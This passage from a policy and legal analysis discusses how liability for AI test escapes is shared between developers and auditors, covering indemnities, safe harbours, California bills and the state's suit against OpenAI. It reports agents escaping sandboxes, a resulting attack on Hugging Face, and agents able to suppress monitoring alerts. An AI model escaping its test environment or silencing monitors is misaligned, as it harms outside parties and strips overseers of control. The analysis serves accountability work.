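Many of these arguments were about matters the parties could have written down before the test. OpenAI says it will review how it and its testers agree on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a run. A contract could assign each of these to one party, with an acceptable failure rate and a deadline for reporting trouble. Irregular also wants rules for sharing transcripts in place beforehand, which would give a judge better evidence than what people at the two companies remember.

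A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Auditors will often want one because they are usually much smaller than developers. But if the developer covers everything, the auditor saves nothing by being careful. In the illustration, the auditor could prevent $1 million of damage by spending $50,000 on isolation. This would save the auditor money if it had to bear more than 5% of the damage. An indemnity that left the auditor with 10% would therefore keep its incentive to spend on isolation and still cover most of its losses.

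The contract between the developer and the auditor can't limit what a victim may claim, because the victim hasn't signed it. Suppose an escape causes $20 million of damage, a court divides the blame equally, and the auditor can pay only $5 million. If each party owes only its own half, the victim receives $15 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either party, which must then try to recover the other's share. The victim receives $20 million, and the developer ends up paying $15 million of it. The developer chose the auditor and could have insisted on more insurance, which helps justify a result that seems harsh on a party only half to blame.

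### Protecting auditors who act in good faith

An auditor can also face legal trouble from the developer. Trying to get past a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, and publishing the findings may lead to a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from such claims if they meet certain conditions.

Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. This protection applies only if the evaluators don't intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, among other conditions. The code is voluntary, and the promise binds only the developer. If an auditor's test reached the internet and damaged someone's website, the promise wouldn't stop the owner from suing.

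Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith auditing without creating "a liability gap", where nobody is answerable for harm. The protection would cover only auditors that follow established best practice. They also propose a body to oversee auditors and, if needed, revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States.

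The condition about best practice is sensible but was hard to apply in 2026, because best practice was still unsettled. Irregular was planning a white paper on it after the incidents. Until a standard exists, an auditor can't know whether it qualifies for protection, and a court would have to decide afterwards what a careful auditor would have done. A minimal standard based on that summer's mistakes could require the auditor to test every connection before a run, check fictional names against real domains each time, and have someone able to stop the run.

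SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the state should certify AI models, and that certification should help developers defend themselves against claims for injury or damage. This would give developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. An injured third party would have a weaker claim because of a certificate they had no part in issuing. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed that AI auditors should enrol with the state, which would collect reports of misconduct. Enrolment would make careless auditors easier to find and discipline, but it wouldn't by itself compensate anyone.

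### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

The White House accord on super intelligence adds a political commitment but no rule for dividing responsibility for harm. ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that the companies' commitments include independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty just for breaking it. A company that publicly claimed to comply but didn't might still face a claim that it had misled the public.

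California has made a claim of that kind over earlier safety promises. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also cites OpenAI's own report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

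California's suit against OpenAI claims that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state asks the court to weigh the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing.

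OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. What happened at Irregular partly supports this reply, because a court may find it harder to say what ordinary care required if every leading developer had similar failures. But a whole industry can be careless, and OpenAI had more control over its own sandbox than its rivals had over Irregular's.

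The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants an order changing how OpenAI operates and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would probably matter more than the penalties. When the case was filed, IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on the state's claims.

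The suit could also discourage developers from commissioning audits. A developer that has read an auditor's warning will find it harder to call a later accident unforeseeable, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the audit. In the illustration, the same motive for not looking raised the risk from 2% to 10%. A court or legislature could remove that motive by also treating the failure to look as carelessness.

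### Whether auditors should be liable

The best argument for making auditors liable comes from Irregular. One problem in an auditor's environment affected four developers, and the auditor could fix it once for all of them. Liability would give auditors a financial reason to find such flaws before tests begin. It would also push them to buy insurance, and an insurer has reason to inspect an auditor's network before selling a policy. Without liability, an outsider harmed in a test might have no claim against the party that made the mistake.

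But most auditors are small, and a large judgment would bankrupt them. An auditor with $5 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 million or $1 billion, so the larger figure adds no deterrence. It may still discourage auditors from taking the work. An auditor rich enough to pay a $1 billion judgment would expect to lose more than it earned from a $500,000 test if the chance of that judgment exceeded 1 in 2,000. An unpaid auditor such as METR would have no fee to offset the loss. Auditors that stayed in the business would avoid the most realistic tests, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. They might also be slower to admit mistakes.

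These objections are strongest when the claim is about an auditor's conclusions rather than its conduct. Suppose the auditor honestly reports that a model seems safe, and the model later helps somebody cause a disaster. The developer chose to release the model, may have earned billions from it, and may have shown the auditor a more cautious version. Making the auditor pay for the disaster would mostly encourage vague reports. Running a test network carelessly is different, because the auditor controls the network and can check it at little expense.

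A reasonable rule would make auditors liable for carelessness in what they control, up to the amount of insurance the law requires them to carry. The limit would not apply if an auditor hid an incident or ignored a known fault. The developer would be responsible for what the model does and would cover any remaining damage from the test, since it supplies the model, usually decides which safeguards to turn off, and benefits from the result.

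This rule depends on auditors being able to buy insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, so that companies know what they are covered for. If insurers won't cover hacking tests, the developer would have to guarantee the auditor's share, which would make the auditor more dependent on the company it is testing. A fund that all the leading developers paid into would be better, because no single developer could threaten to withdraw an auditor's cover after a critical report.
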